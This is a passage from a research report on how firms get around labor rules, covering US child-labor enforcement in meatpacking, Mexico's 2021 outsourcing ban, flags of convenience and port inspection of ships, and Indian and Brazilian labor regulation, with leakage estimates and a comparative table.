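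This ban threatens the client with a far larger loss than a fine. A plant that ships $5 million of beef a day would have $150 million of sales at stake over 30 days, while Packers Sanitation's fine for the 27 children at Grand Island was $408,726. The ban exempts buyers who acquire goods in good faith with the producer's written assurance that it obeyed the law. A supermarket can therefore protect itself by getting this assurance, but the slaughterhouse cannot, because it is the producer. The department used the ban against SL Alabama and Hyundai, but did not use it against the meat companies over Packers Sanitation's cleaners.

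### The American rules in late 2026

The U.S. Department of Labor has had no general regulation on joint employment under wage law since 2021, when it withdrew its 2020 rule, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Courts have applied their own tests. In April 2026 the department proposed a new rule for deciding when a client jointly employs a contractor's workers (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The four main factors are whether the client hires or fires the worker, substantially controls the worker's schedule or conditions, sets the pay, and keeps the employment records. If all four point the same way, they would usually settle the question. Control that a client reserves in a contract would count for less than control it uses.

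Under these four factors, a slaughterhouse would seldom be a joint employer of its cleaners, because the contractor hires, supervises and pays them and keeps their records. The case against Hyundai would also be harder to make because the factors don't include ownership, loans or equipment, though courts could still consider additional factors. Foley & Lardner's *"Joint" at the Hip?* (2026) predicts that the rule will make shared liability less likely.

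The department sent the final version to the White House for review on November 13, 2026, and National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, November 20, 2026* (2026) says it will probably appear in January 2027. The rule may not last. Littler's *Policy Week In Review* (2026) notes that the proposal largely follows the 2020 rule, which a federal court struck down, and Mondaq's *Labor Policy Pendulum Swings Again* (2026) notes that federal courts are free to disagree with the department's rules. The labor board that oversees union rights adopted its own narrow joint-employer test in February 2026, but that test does not govern child labor.

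The new rule would leave the ban on shipping goods in place because the ban is part of the statute. The ban could become the more important tool if the department finds joint employment harder to prove and officials are willing to use the ban.

In the year to September 2024, the U.S. Department of Labor found 4,030 children illegally employed across all industries, down from 5,792 the year before, while its penalties rose from about $8 million to $15.1 million. The count depends on how many workplaces officials inspect, so the fall does not show that fewer children were working. The department later announced that Mar-Jac Poultry would pay $385,000 over violations in Alabama under a May 2025 court judgment (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025). A staffing agency had placed a 16-year-old at the company's Mississippi plant, where he died in 2023.

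### What Mexican firms gained from outsourcing

In Mexico, outsourced workers often made the product itself, rather than working as cleaners or guards. *Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsourced workers' share of manufacturing jobs rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2021. Large firms used them most.

Mexican employers must share 10 percent of their profits with their employees. Some firms avoided this by keeping the profits in one company with no employees and hiring the workers through another that made almost no profit. For example, a factory with a profit of 100 million pesos would owe its employees 10 million. If a shell company employed the workers instead and reported a profit of 1 million, they would share only 100,000.

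Other firms used an outside staffing company, which registered the workers with the social security authority as earning the minimum wage. The staffing company paid the rest of their wages in bonuses, grocery vouchers and other forms that did not count toward contributions. The workers kept their access to public health care but built up smaller pensions. Some staffing companies also issued inflated or fake invoices so that the client could claim tax deductions, and returned part of the money in cash.

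Mexico's Congress tightened the rules in 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2017. Among other duties, clients had to admit inspectors and keep documents on the staffing company's taxes and contributions, but outsourcing kept growing.

The law of April 2021 banned the supply of personnel altogether. A firm may still buy specialized services outside its main business, such as cleaning, catering and security, but only from contractors on a public register. These contractors must renew their registration every three years and give the government their contracts and payroll data. The law also made clients liable for the payroll taxes and social security contributions of subcontracted workers, and raised penalties. Firms had three months to move outsourced workers onto their own payrolls, but the deadline was later extended to the end of August.

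### What the ban changed

Estefan and colleagues used government surveys of several thousand factories. They compared factories that had outsourced at least one worker just before the ban with those that had outsourced none, and followed both groups through 2024. Like the Indian sibling comparison, this one assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban.

| Effect at factories that had outsourced | Estimate for 2024 | Range if the groups were already drifting apart |
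|---|---|---|
| Outsourced workers, as a share of all staff before the ban | −60.5 points | −79 to −44 |
| Directly hired workers, same measure | +60.1 points | +39 to +83 |
| All workers, same measure | −0.4 points | −15 to +16 |
| Total pay and benefits per worker | +16.4% | −6 to +40 |
| Part of that rise due to social security payments | +7.4 points | +2.5 to +12.3 |
| Total labor cost | −2.5% | −25 to +22 |

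The last column allows for the possibility that, even without the ban, the two groups would have diverged as much as they ever had before it. The fall in outsourcing easily holds up under this assumption. Outsourced workers had made up 68.5 percent of the staff at these factories, so a fall of 60.5 percentage points cut their share by 88 percent. The rise in social security payments also holds up, but the rise in total pay is less certain.

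The timing of the pay gains makes them more believable. They peaked in May, when Mexican law requires firms to distribute profit shares, and in December, when it requires them to pay a Christmas bonus. An unrelated boom among large factories would be unlikely to follow that schedule.

Factories reported only what they paid the staffing company, not what the workers received, so Estefan and colleagues had to estimate the workers' earlier pay from the average share of revenue that staffing companies spent on labor. Because of this weakness, they also used social security records to look for groups of at least ten workers who moved together from a professional services firm to a manufacturer between July and September 2021. These workers' registered wages rose by an average of 8.3 percent in 2021 relative to those of similar workers whom manufacturers already employed directly, and the average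 gain over the period to 2023 was 10.4 percent.

The registered wage in those records could rise without any change in take-home pay if an employer had registered a worker at the minimum wage and paid the rest in vouchers. The higher registered wage would still mean a better pension. The method also follows only workers whom firms transferred, so it cannot show what happened to anyone they let go.

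Most of the rise in registered wages came from workers joining a higher-paying firm, which fits Weil's argument that an employer's own staff share in its success. But the factories stopped paying fees to staffing companies, so their labor costs did not rise, and their profit margins did not change. Estefan and colleagues infer that outsourcing had mainly served to reduce taxes, contributions and profit shares rather than to organize production better. The government had also made direct hiring less expensive for very profitable firms by capping each worker's profit share at three months' pay or the worker's average share over the previous three years, whichever was higher. That concession may partly explain why the transition went smoothly.

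The later version of the study found no significant effect of the ban on output, productivity, investment or the chance that a factory closed. The first version, *Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, January 2024), had reported less investment and more closures. The later version has more years of data, but the change is a reason to treat its findings on investment and closures with some caution. The results for output and investment also rely on a smaller group of factories, because the statistics agency replaced more than half of its annual sample after 2021.

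### Relabeling and small firms

A factory could have kept its outsourced machine operators by calling them a specialized service. Estefan and colleagues did not directly test whether factories did this, but their figures limit how common it can have been in manufacturing. The surveys count specialized contractors as neither outsourced nor directly hired workers, so widespread relabeling would have reduced outsourced jobs without an equal rise in direct jobs.

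The two changes differed by only 0.4 points. If relabeling explains the whole gap, the leakage rate was under 1 percent. If total staff fell by 15 points, the lowest figure in the wider range, and every missing worker had been relabeled, the rate was 25 percent. The same limit applies if a factory turned its workers into nominally independent contractors, because the survey counts them separately too. The law treats that practice as fraud.

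This reasoning applies only to factories. In a hotel or an office, it is harder to say where the main business ends, so a firm could more easily describe its receptionists or programmers as a specialized service. The study concentrates on manufacturing, so it offers no evidence about whether hotels or offices relabeled workers this way.

The study also provides little evidence about small firms. They had outsourced less to begin with, so the average effect mostly describes large ones. The part of the study that uses Mexico's economic census excludes establishments that kept no proper accounts, which held 37 percent of all employment. The researchers did check whether more firms opened or closed in areas with more outsourcing, and found no effect. That check would probably have detected a wave of new small workshops taking over the banned work, but it might have missed a modest shift to informal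 firms.

### Making the client liable or banning the arrangement

Mexico's ban is easier to enforce than joint-employment rules. If a machine operator works on a factory's main production line but is on another company's payroll, that is evidence of a violation. American officials have to prove how much control the client had, which takes time. In Alabama, more than three and a half years passed between the girl's last shift and a ruling that only allowed the case to continue.

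A ban also takes business away from honest contractors, while liability lets a client keep using a contractor it trusts. Mexican firms seem to have given up little of value, but a ban could do more damage where contractors supply skills or equipment the client lacks.

Direct employment also does not guarantee that a firm will obey child labor law. The larger company can no longer blame a contractor and must pay the fine itself, but someone still has to detect the violations.

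Mexico's ban would not have stopped a slaughterhouse from hiring Packers Sanitation, because firms may still contract out cleaning. The contractor would have had to register and send the government its payroll data. Officials could have checked the names in that data against school records, but a child who used an adult's papers would have appeared there as an adult.

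## Ships registered under foreign flags

When a factory or slaughterhouse brings in a contractor, the work stays under the same country's law. A shipowner can change the law that governs a crew by registering the ship in another country, without moving the work.

A merchant ship has the nationality and flies the flag of the state that registers it. At sea, the flag state's law governs most of what happens on board, including hours, contracts and the size of the crew. According to the preamble to the ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention (MLC)*, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the flag state responsible for labor conditions and crewing. But each state decides which ships to register. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. Panama, for example, has no citizenship requirement, according to Price and De Obarrio (2026),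 in *Shipping 2026*. A Greek owner can therefore employ Filipino sailors under Panamanian law on a ship that never visits Panama.

Moving a ship to another flag costs very little and can require little more than new papers. In 1935 the American company Standard Oil moved 25 tankers from the flag of Danzig, then a self-governing city on the Baltic, to Panama's. The historian Carlisle reports in *Danzig* that Panama's fee was $151,095, less than 60 cents per ton of the ships' size. A Hamburg firm went on managing the tankers for two or three years, and the German crews stayed until 1939.

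### Liquor, war and wages

Panama opened its register to foreign owners in 1919. Carlisle writes that its users over the next two decades included liquor smugglers, banana carriers, a Norwegian whaling fleet and ships running guns to Spain.

In the best-known early transfers, two American liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, moved to Panama's flag in 1922, just after the attorney general ruled that Prohibition applied to American ships on the high seas. *America's Merchant Marine*, a newspaper report from that December in Papers Past, states that passengers canceled more than 50 bookings on the *Resolute* alone after the ruling, one of them worth $28,000. The company said the investment and management would remain wholly American. An official of the American shipowners' association said Prohibition added to older handicaps such as higher wages.

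One possible reason for those higher wages was the Seamen's Act of 1915. It required three quarters of the crew in each department to understand their officers' orders, which made it harder to run Pacific liners with low-paid Chinese crews. The Pacific Mail company blamed the Act when it sold its largest ships that year. But changing flags did not free an owner from the whole Act, because parts of it also applied to foreign ships in American ports. One section let sailors demand half the wages they had earned, and in 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a British sailor's claim under it against a British ship. Nobody seems to have measured how many ships the Act drove away. In 1922, at least, the owners' account and the canceled bookings both suggest that Prohibition was the reason for changing flags.

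Crew costs do not explain the 1935 transfer from Danzig either, since the crews did not change. A semi-official company history says that Standard Oil feared a Nazi takeover of the city, though Carlisle suspects this explanation is partly hindsight. He thinks low taxes and freedom from German social legislation had kept the ships in Danzig during the 1920s.

In 1939, shipowners moved American ships to foreign flags mainly because of neutrality law. Congress barred American ships from the ports of countries at war, and Roosevelt (1939), in *Excerpts from the Press Conference*, estimated that this would idle 25 to 35 ships and their crews. When a reporter asked him about 15 Standard Oil tankers that had moved to Panamanian registry in September, Roosevelt replied that the transfer was perfectly legal.

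By then United States Lines had also asked to transfer ships to a Panamanian company. Papers Past's *U.S.A. Ships*, a report from that November, says the crews would not be American and labor groups were indignant. Secretary of State Cordell Hull said the plan evaded the spirit, if not the letter, of the law, the Waikato Times' *Transfer of Ships* (1939) reported. Roosevelt later vetoed the transfer of eight ships, and Panama also refused to take them, according to Papers Past's *America's Ships*.

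The American government could block transfers to foreign flags because owners needed its permission to leave the American register. The United States Maritime Commission refused permission for 18 vessels in the year to October 1939. It said it used the power sparingly, mainly to keep ships from entering illicit trade or harming American commerce. Such a power also does not apply to ships that Americans buy abroad and never register at home.

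### Liberia and the growth after 1945

Carlisle's *The “American Century” Implemented* (1980) reports that by the end of the Second World War, Panama's officials were demanding so many private payments that shipowners wanted another flag. Riots and coups in Panama between 1947 and 1949 also worried the owners. Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state, set up a company that organized a registry for Liberia, and Standard Oil's lawyers helped write the maritime code. In March 1949, a tanker owned by the Greek shipowner Stavros Niarchos became the first ship to join. Liberia's registered tonnage passed Panama's in 1955, according to the Liberian Registry's *Sharing Our Milestones*.

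Cost was the main reason for this growth. Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State* describes an explosive increase in American-owned tonnage under the two flags in the 1950s, when the American flag had become expensive. The saving is hard to divide between wages and taxes because an owner who changed flags could cut both at once. A 1954 article from the U.S. Naval Institute notes that Panama had no income tax and charged about $1 a ton to register a ship. It also cites testimony that responsible American owners kept their Panamanian ships in the same condition as their American ones and needed the foreign flag to compete.

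The 1990s provide better evidence of what owners were paying for. The Isle of Man, a British dependency, charged a single fee of £375 plus the cost of a survey, with no income tax or yearly tonnage tax. It was the cheapest register for large tankers, but it required ships to be well maintained. Panama and Liberia charged much more and still had far more tonnage. Carlisle (2009), in *Second Registers*, concludes that many owners chose to pay more for a less regulated flag. Taxes and fees alone cannot explain this choice, though habit may explain some of it, since banks and lawyers already knew the two larger registers well.

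The traditional maritime countries responded by relaxing their own rules. Between 1984 and 1998, eleven of them, including Norway, Denmark and Germany, set up second registers with lower taxes and more freedom to hire foreign crews. Some of these registers kept ships from leaving, but an owner who had never thought of leaving could now replace a Norwegian crew with a cheaper one under Norway's flag. A leakage rate that counted only the ships that went abroad would miss this effect.

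### One company for each ship

A ship often has ties to other countries besides the one whose flag it flies. The Yorkshire Post's *Flags of Convenience Small Republics Register Large Fleets of Tankers* pointed out that the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off England in 1967, had an American owner, a Liberian flag, an Italian crew and a British charterer. By then, owners had also been separating the ownership of ships from their operation for decades. According to a 1923 textbook quoted in GG Archives' *United American Lines (Harriman Line)*, the company operating the *Reliance* and the *Resolute* owned no steamers.

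In a typical modern arrangement, an investor in Athens might set up ten companies in Liberia, each owning one ship. Each company hires the same manager in Cyprus to run its ship, and the manager asks an agency in Manila to find a crew. A sailor signs a contract with the Liberian company that owns his ship, although he may deal only with the agency and the captain. The company passes its earnings to the investor and keeps little except the ship and its debts.

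Suppose freight rates fall and the company stops paying its 20 sailors, who are soon owed $8,000 each, or $160,000 in total. In most countries they have a maritime lien, a claim against the ship itself. They can ask a court in the port to seize and sell the ship, and their wages usually rank ahead of the bank's mortgage. If the ship sells for $3 million, they will probably be paid, though it may take months. If the ship is old and sells for only $400,000, and the court's costs and other claims that rank ahead of wages take $300,000, the sailors will share the remaining $100,000.

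Creditors usually can't seize the investor's other nine ships, because each belongs to a different company. South Africa is an exception, since its law lets a creditor seize another ship under the same control. Philippine law makes the recruitment agency jointly liable with the foreign employer for the wages. This is a form of chain liability that applies to a local intermediary instead of the firm at the top.

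The sailors may not know who the investor is. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a group of unions, wants flag states to record the real owner and contact details before they register a ship, according to India Shipping News' *More than 6,000 seafarers were left stranded in 2025 without pay*. In shipping the employer is hard to find, whereas British inspectors of homework had needed lists to find the workers.

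### How many ships, and how many abandoned crews

At the start of 2025, ships registered in Liberia made up 17.4 percent of the world's cargo-carrying capacity and those registered in Panama 15.2 percent, according to World Ports' *UNCTAD*, a summary of the United Nations trade and development agency's yearly shipping review. Together with the Marshall Islands, they accounted for 46.5 percent. An undated estimate in ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* gives the ten largest open registries a combined share of 55 percent.

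The three leading flags had only 16.2 percent of ships by number. Their average ship was therefore four to five times as large as the average ship under other flags, which matters when comparing flags by how often their crews get into trouble.

A shipowner abandons a crew by leaving them without pay for at least two months, without food and other support, or without the fare home. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, according to the Nautilus Federation's *ITF warns seafarer abandonment has reached record levels* (2026). That was 32 percent more people than in 2024 and the highest number on record. Euronews (2026) reported that the number of abandoned ships rose for the sixth year in a row. The Maritime Executive reports that these crews were owed $25.8 million, of which the ITF recovered $16.5 million, or 64 percent.

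Of the 410 abandoned ships, 337 flew what the ITF considers flags of convenience. The ITF estimates that about 30 percent of the world's ships fly such flags. By those figures, a ship flying one was about eleven times as likely to be abandoned as a ship that wasn't.

That ratio probably exaggerates the effect of the flag. The ITF decides which registers are flags of convenience, and Carlisle notes that it has left out some open registries known for fairly good labor practices, so the comparison is partly circular. Owners close to bankruptcy may also choose the cheapest flag, and would have abandoned their crews under any other. Fishing boats and ferries that stay near home are also less likely to strand a crew abroad.

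The large open registries do well on other measures. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flags on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and the treaties each state has ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas each had no more than one bad mark in the latest ratings. This is compatible with the ITF's figures if abandonment is concentrated on old ships under smaller flags. But ratifying a treaty does not ensure that crews are paid, so the table is weak evidence about how they live.

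### Inspection in port

Flag states compete for registration fees, and a strict one may lose its ships to a lenient one. Ports have more leverage because ships must call where the customers are. An owner can switch a tanker from Norway's flag to Panama's in a few days, but the tanker must still enter Rotterdam to deliver oil there. Port inspectors can also hold every ship to the same standard, so an owner gains nothing there by choosing a lenient flag. Some AI rules similarly apply wherever people use a system's output.

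Ports compete too, and a single strict port might lose traffic to its neighbors. European countries dealt with this by acting together. A 1978 agreement on checking working conditions led to the broader Paris Memorandum of Understanding in 1982, after Liberian-registered tankers had caused oil spills off Britain, the United States and France. Members inspect a set share of visiting ships, pool their results, and put each flag on a white, grey or black list according to how often they have detained its ships. Carlisle explains that delays and bad publicity made the worst flags less attractive to owners and their customers. This gives a large registry a commercial reason to refuse bad ships.

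The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention, adopted in 2006 and in force since 2013, extended port inspection to a full set of labor standards. Officials in a country that has ratified it may inspect any foreign ship that calls at its ports. They normally have to accept a valid certificate from the ship's flag state, but the ILO's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, as amended* (2019) allows a more detailed inspection if the papers are missing or doubtful, the ship seems to break the standards, somebody complains, or there is reason to think the owner changed flags to avoid the rules. Officials can hold a ship in port for serious or repeated breaches until the owner corrects them or agrees on a plan to do so.

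An owner cannot escape these checks by registering a ship in a state that has not ratified the convention, because the convention forbids ports from treating such ships more favorably than others. The Bahamas Maritime Authority explains that in practice this rule applies mainly to port inspections. A ship from a non-ratifying state cannot hold the convention's certificate, so it cannot use one to avoid the closer inspection.

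Members of the Paris agreement carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and in recent years have detained ships in about 4 percent of them, mostly over safety. In the convention's first year, they recorded 3,447 labor deficiencies, about 7 percent of all deficiencies, and detained 113 ships over them. These figures count only what inspectors found. Inspectors can easily see a dirty kitchen, but a captain can falsify records of hours or wages, as employers of American homeworkers did in the 1930s.

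Detention also costs some owners much more than others. Suppose two shipowners each underpay 20 sailors by $500 a month. If inspectors discover this after a year, they detain the ship for five days and make the owner pay the missing wages.

| | Old coastal freighter | Modern tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Wages withheld in a year | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Ship's earnings per day | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Earnings lost in five days | $25,000 | $300,000 |
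| Total cost of being caught | $145,000 | $420,000 |
| Chance of detection at which paying properly is cheaper | 83% | 29% |

The amounts are invented, but they illustrate why port inspection may deter violations by owners of valuable ships but have little effect on owners of old ships. Low penalties weaken the American minimum wage in the same way.

Since 2017 the convention has required owners to carry insurance that pays for an abandoned crew's journey home and up to four months of their unpaid wages. In the example above, the insurer would pay each of the 20 sailors up to that limit without waiting for a court to sell the ship.

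The convention doesn't cover every port. Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, reported in May 2026 that the United States and many Gulf states had still not ratified it. The Middle East had the most abandoned ships of any region in 2025, though this may be because of its heavy shipping traffic and unrelated to ratification.

### Ships under false flags

Port inspection works less well when a ship's customers do not care about its papers. Many tankers in the so-called shadow fleet, which carries Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil in defiance of Western sanctions, change flags frequently. Some claim the flag of a country that has not registered them.

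In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* on its way to a Russian port. It was purportedly registered in Djibouti, but Djibouti denied this. Inspectors found about 40 faults and released the ship roughly two weeks later, after the faults had been corrected and it had a valid flag. In December American forces seized the *Skipper* near Venezuela. It was flying Guyana's flag, but Guyana's maritime authority said the ship was not on its register. In January 2026 American forces seized another tanker, the *Bella 1*, whose crew had painted a Russian flag on the hull during the chase.

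In these cases governments had to stop the ships at sea because the ports where they loaded and unloaded had let them keep sailing. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, is preparing guidelines on registration, partly to deal with fraud, but they will not be binding.

A sailor on a falsely flagged ship is worse off than one on a ship registered in even a lenient country. The country whose flag the ship falsely flies owes him nothing, and an insurer may refuse to pay his wages because the ship's papers were false.

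## What the labor cases share and where they differ

Employers found ways around rules as different as the British Factory Acts and the labor standards for ships. The table compares nine of these rules. "No figure" means that no known source gives one, and a dash means there is no estimate to judge.

| Case | What the rule restricted | Route out | Was the move legal? | How much moved | Quality of the estimate | What reduced it |
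|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1867–1914 | Long hours, later low pay | Small workshops, then homes | Mostly, until the law reached each | No figure | — | Inspecting workshops; perhaps minimum rates in boxmaking |
| American homework bans, 1933–35 | Paid work at home | Exemption certificates, secret homework | Only with a certificate | At most 26% at the firms studied | Fair, but relies on firms' own reports | A union in the shops, national coverage |
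| India, 1986 | Hiring children in listed trades | Farms and family businesses | Yes | No figure; banned work did not measurably fall | — | Not known |
| Bangladesh, 1990s | Children in export clothing factories | Other workshops, street work, housework | Partly | No figure | — | Not known |
| Sialkot, from 1997 | Children stitching footballs | Homes, nearby districts, other trades | Partly; some of it broke a voluntary agreement | No figure | — | Stitching centers, later machines |
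| Clothing suppliers, 2013–14 | Factories the buyer had not approved | Unlisted subcontractors | Usually, but it broke the buyer's rules | 36% of one middleman's orders, not a leakage rate | Good for those orders only | Perhaps closer watch by major brands |
| American meatpacking | Children cleaning machines | Cleaning contractors | No | No figure | — | Not known |
| Mexico, 2021 | Outsourcing a firm's main work | Relabeling it as a specialized service | No | Between under 1% and 25% at factories | Good for factories, none for hotels or offices | A ban that inspectors can check easily |
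| Ships | National rules on crews and pay | Foreign flags | Yes, if the registration is genuine | No figure | — | Joint inspection in port |

Leakage rates are available only for the American homework bans and the Mexican reform, and in both cases the upper limit is about a quarter. That is probably lower than usual, because researchers could calculate these rates only where firms had records of their workers from before and after the ban, and such records also help inspectors. In the cases without a rate, the work often went to people nobody had listed.

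A statistical test of why leakage differed would need more than nine cases and a common measure. It is more useful to compare pairs of cases, or pairs of industries within a case, that were alike in most ways but had different results.

### Moving the work or changing the employer

Leakage may depend partly on how easily somebody can split off the work and carry it away. Cotton spinning needed an engine and stayed in the mills, while sewing moved to bedrooms. But portable work doesn't always leak. A coat is nearly as easy to carry home as a necktie, yet under the same kind of ban, American factories took in 94 workers for every 100 who had finished men's clothing at home, and only 52 for every 100 homeworkers in neckwear.

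A firm can use contract labor or a foreign flag to avoid labor rules without moving the work, if the law lets it put another employer's name on the payroll or another country's flag on the ship.

India's Industrial Disputes Act requires plants with more than 100 workers, or 50 in some states, to get government permission before dismissing anyone. The Act protects only permanent staff, so a plant can send back workers from a staffing company at any time. A 1970 law restricted such contract workers to tasks that were not part of a plant's regular work, but it was unclear whether a plant that broke this rule would have to hire the contract workers permanently. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that it would not.

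Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis (2025), in *Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India*, found that contract workers rose from 21 to 40 percent of the workforce at plants with more than 100 workers between 2000 and 2015. At plants with fewer than 50, where little or no dismissal law applied, the share rose only from 14 to 17 percent. The increase was also larger near places that already had many staffing companies. The dismissal law may not account for all of the 16-point difference between the two increases, since other studies they cite link contract labor to competition from imports and to employers trying to weaken permanent workers' bargaining power.

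Mexico, by contrast, passed a law in 2021 banning the kind of outsourcing that the Indian court had made safer for firms, and outsourcing at the affected factories fell by 88 percent. The work was about equally hard to move in both countries' factories, so that cannot explain the difference. The law on who may employ the workers explains it much better.

The Indian case also suggests that leakage can bring gains. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that easier access to contract labor raised manufacturing productivity by 7.3 percent, because managers of large, productive plants had been afraid to hire people they could not later dismiss. This figure comes from a model in which the gain occurs once and long-run growth barely changes. The contract workers did not get the job protection that the Act was meant to provide. Researchers detected no loss of productivity from Mexico's ban.

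### Who gains by reporting

The cases of the union in American men's clothing and the inspectors in European ports both support the view that a ban works when someone on the spot can see violations and has something to gain, or at least has little to lose, by reporting them.

Other cases suggest that reporting also depends on what the law allows, whether workers can risk complaining, and whether they have a reason to. New York's neckwear workers had a union too, but it could do little about homework that an exemption certificate made legal. Artificial-flower makers who obeyed the ban lost money to those who did not, which gave them good reason to complain, yet evasion remained common. East London's tailoresses knew what they earned but feared losing their work. The clothing middleman's staff visited unapproved workshops for their job and had nothing to gain by telling the buyers.

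A complaint also does little good if no inspector comes. In Brazil, workers, former workers and unions can report an employer to the labor ministry, but the country had only about 2,400 inspectors in 2016, or one for every 19,000 registered workers (Lira, Freguglia and colleagues, 2026, *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door*). Inspectors check about 5 percent of registered workplaces a year, and complaints can wait in a backlog.

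None of these cases isolates the effect of reporting. Men's clothing also differed from the other trades in needing skilled hand sewers, and no study has compared otherwise similar workplaces with and without someone who gained by reporting.

### What more inspection did in Brazil

*Inequality and Employment in a Dual Economy* (Almeida and Carneiro, 2007) measured the effect of labor inspection in Brazil. The labor ministry may send more inspectors where more firms break the law, so simply comparing cities would be misleading. The paper instead used the distance inspectors had to drive from their regional offices. Distant cities tend to get fewer visits, but distance matters less in a state with many inspectors. The paper therefore compared the gap between near and distant cities in well-staffed states with the same gap in poorly staffed ones. This removes the influence of other differences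 between near and distant cities, such as roads and markets, as long as that influence doesn't vary with the number of inspectors.

They found that 10 percent more enforcement reduced the share of informal workers by 1.5 percentage points and raised unemployment by 0.9 points. The fall in informal work is the opposite of what a simple account of leakage predicts, which is that inspections make registered workers more expensive and push jobs into the informal sector.

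*Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality* (Almeida and Carneiro 2012), the published version, explains why informality might fall. Suppose a registered job pays the minimum wage of 100, and the employer has been withholding benefits worth 20. If an inspection forces him to provide them, the minimum wage prevents him from cutting pay to 80 to compensate, so the job becomes worth 120. Someone earning 110 informally would then prefer the registered job. But the employer may hire fewer people at the higher cost, and some of those who want his jobs will be unemployed while they look for one.

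The main risk is that something else about distant cities in well-staffed states reduced informality. The online appendix, *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality* (2011), found no sign that such cities differed in income, industry or access to courts. But it also shows that the inspection figures are from 2002 and the employment figures are from the 2000 census, so the result depends on the assumption that inspectors were visiting roughly the same places in 2000.

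Lira and colleagues used records of about 1.3 million inspections from 2007 to 2017 to compare inspected workplaces with others that inspectors had not yet reached. Registered employment at the inspected workplaces fell by 7.8 percent within three years, mainly because firms hired fewer people. Even firms that received no penalty shrank. Firms fined for using unregistered workers grew slightly, mostly because they registered those workers.

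These data cover only registered jobs, so some of the missing jobs might have continued informally. Workers employed at the time of an inspection were no less likely to have a registered job three years later, which suggests that firms did not push many of them into unregistered work. The study cannot show what happened to people the firms would otherwise have hired.

Informal work also exists inside registered firms. Large Brazilian firms employ unregistered workers, though at lower rates than small ones, according to Santos's 2024 summary for the Inter-American Development Bank, *How Does the Enforcement of Labor Market Regulations Affect Informality and Firms?* Inspectors can therefore find some informal work by checking registered firms, without having to locate hidden workshops.

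### Laws that name a place, a firm size or a product

When a law covers only certain places, firms can legally move the work elsewhere, as New York firms did when they sent homework to other states. Wider coverage removes that option but doesn't prevent evasion. Under the national codes of 1933, some flower makers still gave out homework in secret.

Few firms in India stayed small to avoid labor laws that apply only above a certain size. At most 1.3 percent of manufacturing workers were in firms that had stopped at nine workers to avoid the Factories Act. Under the dismissal law, large plants could keep growing by using contract workers. Both findings suggest that firms would rather ignore a threshold, or change who counts as a worker, than give up the advantages of size.

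*Can Labor Regulation Hinder Economic Performance?* (Besley and Burgess, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of how much production Indian labor law pushed into small firms. Indian states can amend the Industrial Disputes Act, which applies to registered manufacturers but not to small unregistered ones. Besley and Burgess read 113 amendments and scored each 1 if it favored workers, −1 if it favored employers and 0 if neutral. They kept a running total of each state's scores and compared it with the state's manufacturing output from 1958 to 1992.

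Registered output fell by about 19 percent after pro-worker amendments and unregistered output rose by 8.6 percent, according to the estimates given in Okudaira (奥平, 2006), *労働規制は経済パフォーマンスを悪化させるか？*, a Japanese review of the study. Registered manufacturing made up about 9 percent of state output and unregistered manufacturing 5 percent, so for every 100 rupees of state output, registered firms lost about 1.7 rupees of production and unregistered firms gained about 0.4. On these figures, roughly a quarter of the lost production reappeared in unregistered firms. The share would probably be higher if counted in workers, since small workshops tend to use more labor for the same output.

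These figures depend on scores that critics have attacked. Bhattacharjea (2006), in *Labour Market Regulation and Industrial Performance in India*, argues that Besley and Burgess misclassified amendments and added up the scores in a misleading way. Some of Besley and Burgess's choices are open to dispute. They classified a 1987 amendment in Andhra Pradesh as pro-employer, although it let the state prohibit lockouts by employers as well as strikes by workers. They also counted four pro-worker amendments as one if a state passed them in the same year, so a year of major reform could get the same score as a year with a single minor change.

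Bhattacharjea also objects that the scores ignore court rulings and enforcement. The Supreme Court decision of 2001 made the dismissal law much easier to escape without amending it. The decision came after the period Besley and Burgess studied, but their method would have recorded no change even if it had covered that year.

Besley and Burgess acknowledge another problem. Their result holds when they leave out West Bengal, the state with the most pro-worker amendments, but disappears when they allow each state its own long-term trend. States that favored workers may have been losing industry for other reasons. The estimate that a quarter of production moved is therefore more an illustration of the method than a reliable measurement.

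India has since replaced these laws, along with others, 29 in all, with four codes that took effect on November 21, 2025, according to SPRF's *India's New Labour Codes*. Some states had already raised the dismissal threshold from 100 to 300 workers and relaxed the Factories Act. *Deregulation of labour laws and the jobs promise*, a policy brief from ICPP at Ashoka University, reports that employment and output at plants in those states rose by 5 percent relative to other states. This suggests the thresholds had kept some firms from growing, but the states changed several rules at once, so the increase cannot be attributed to the dismissal threshold alone.

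A law that follows the product through the supply chain should be the hardest to evade, because the garment has to reach the shop no matter who sews it. Australia's outworker rules, California's 2022 law and the American ban on shipping goods from workplaces that used illegal child labor all work roughly this way. The argument for such laws is persuasive, but there is little evidence of how well they work.

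### Whether displaced workers had another income

Workers who lose their only income have a reason to help an employer evade a ban. The families of Sialkot's child stitchers relied on the children's earnings. Most of Mexico's outsourced factory workers, by contrast, appear to have moved to the client company's payroll and had little reason to want outsourcing back.

Income cannot explain all the differences, however. Homeworkers in all five American industries were poor and lost their homework during the Depression, but illegal homework was common in the flower trade and rare in men's clothing. The difference was that factories in men's clothing offered a better living than continuing to work at home, while flower factories sometimes did not.

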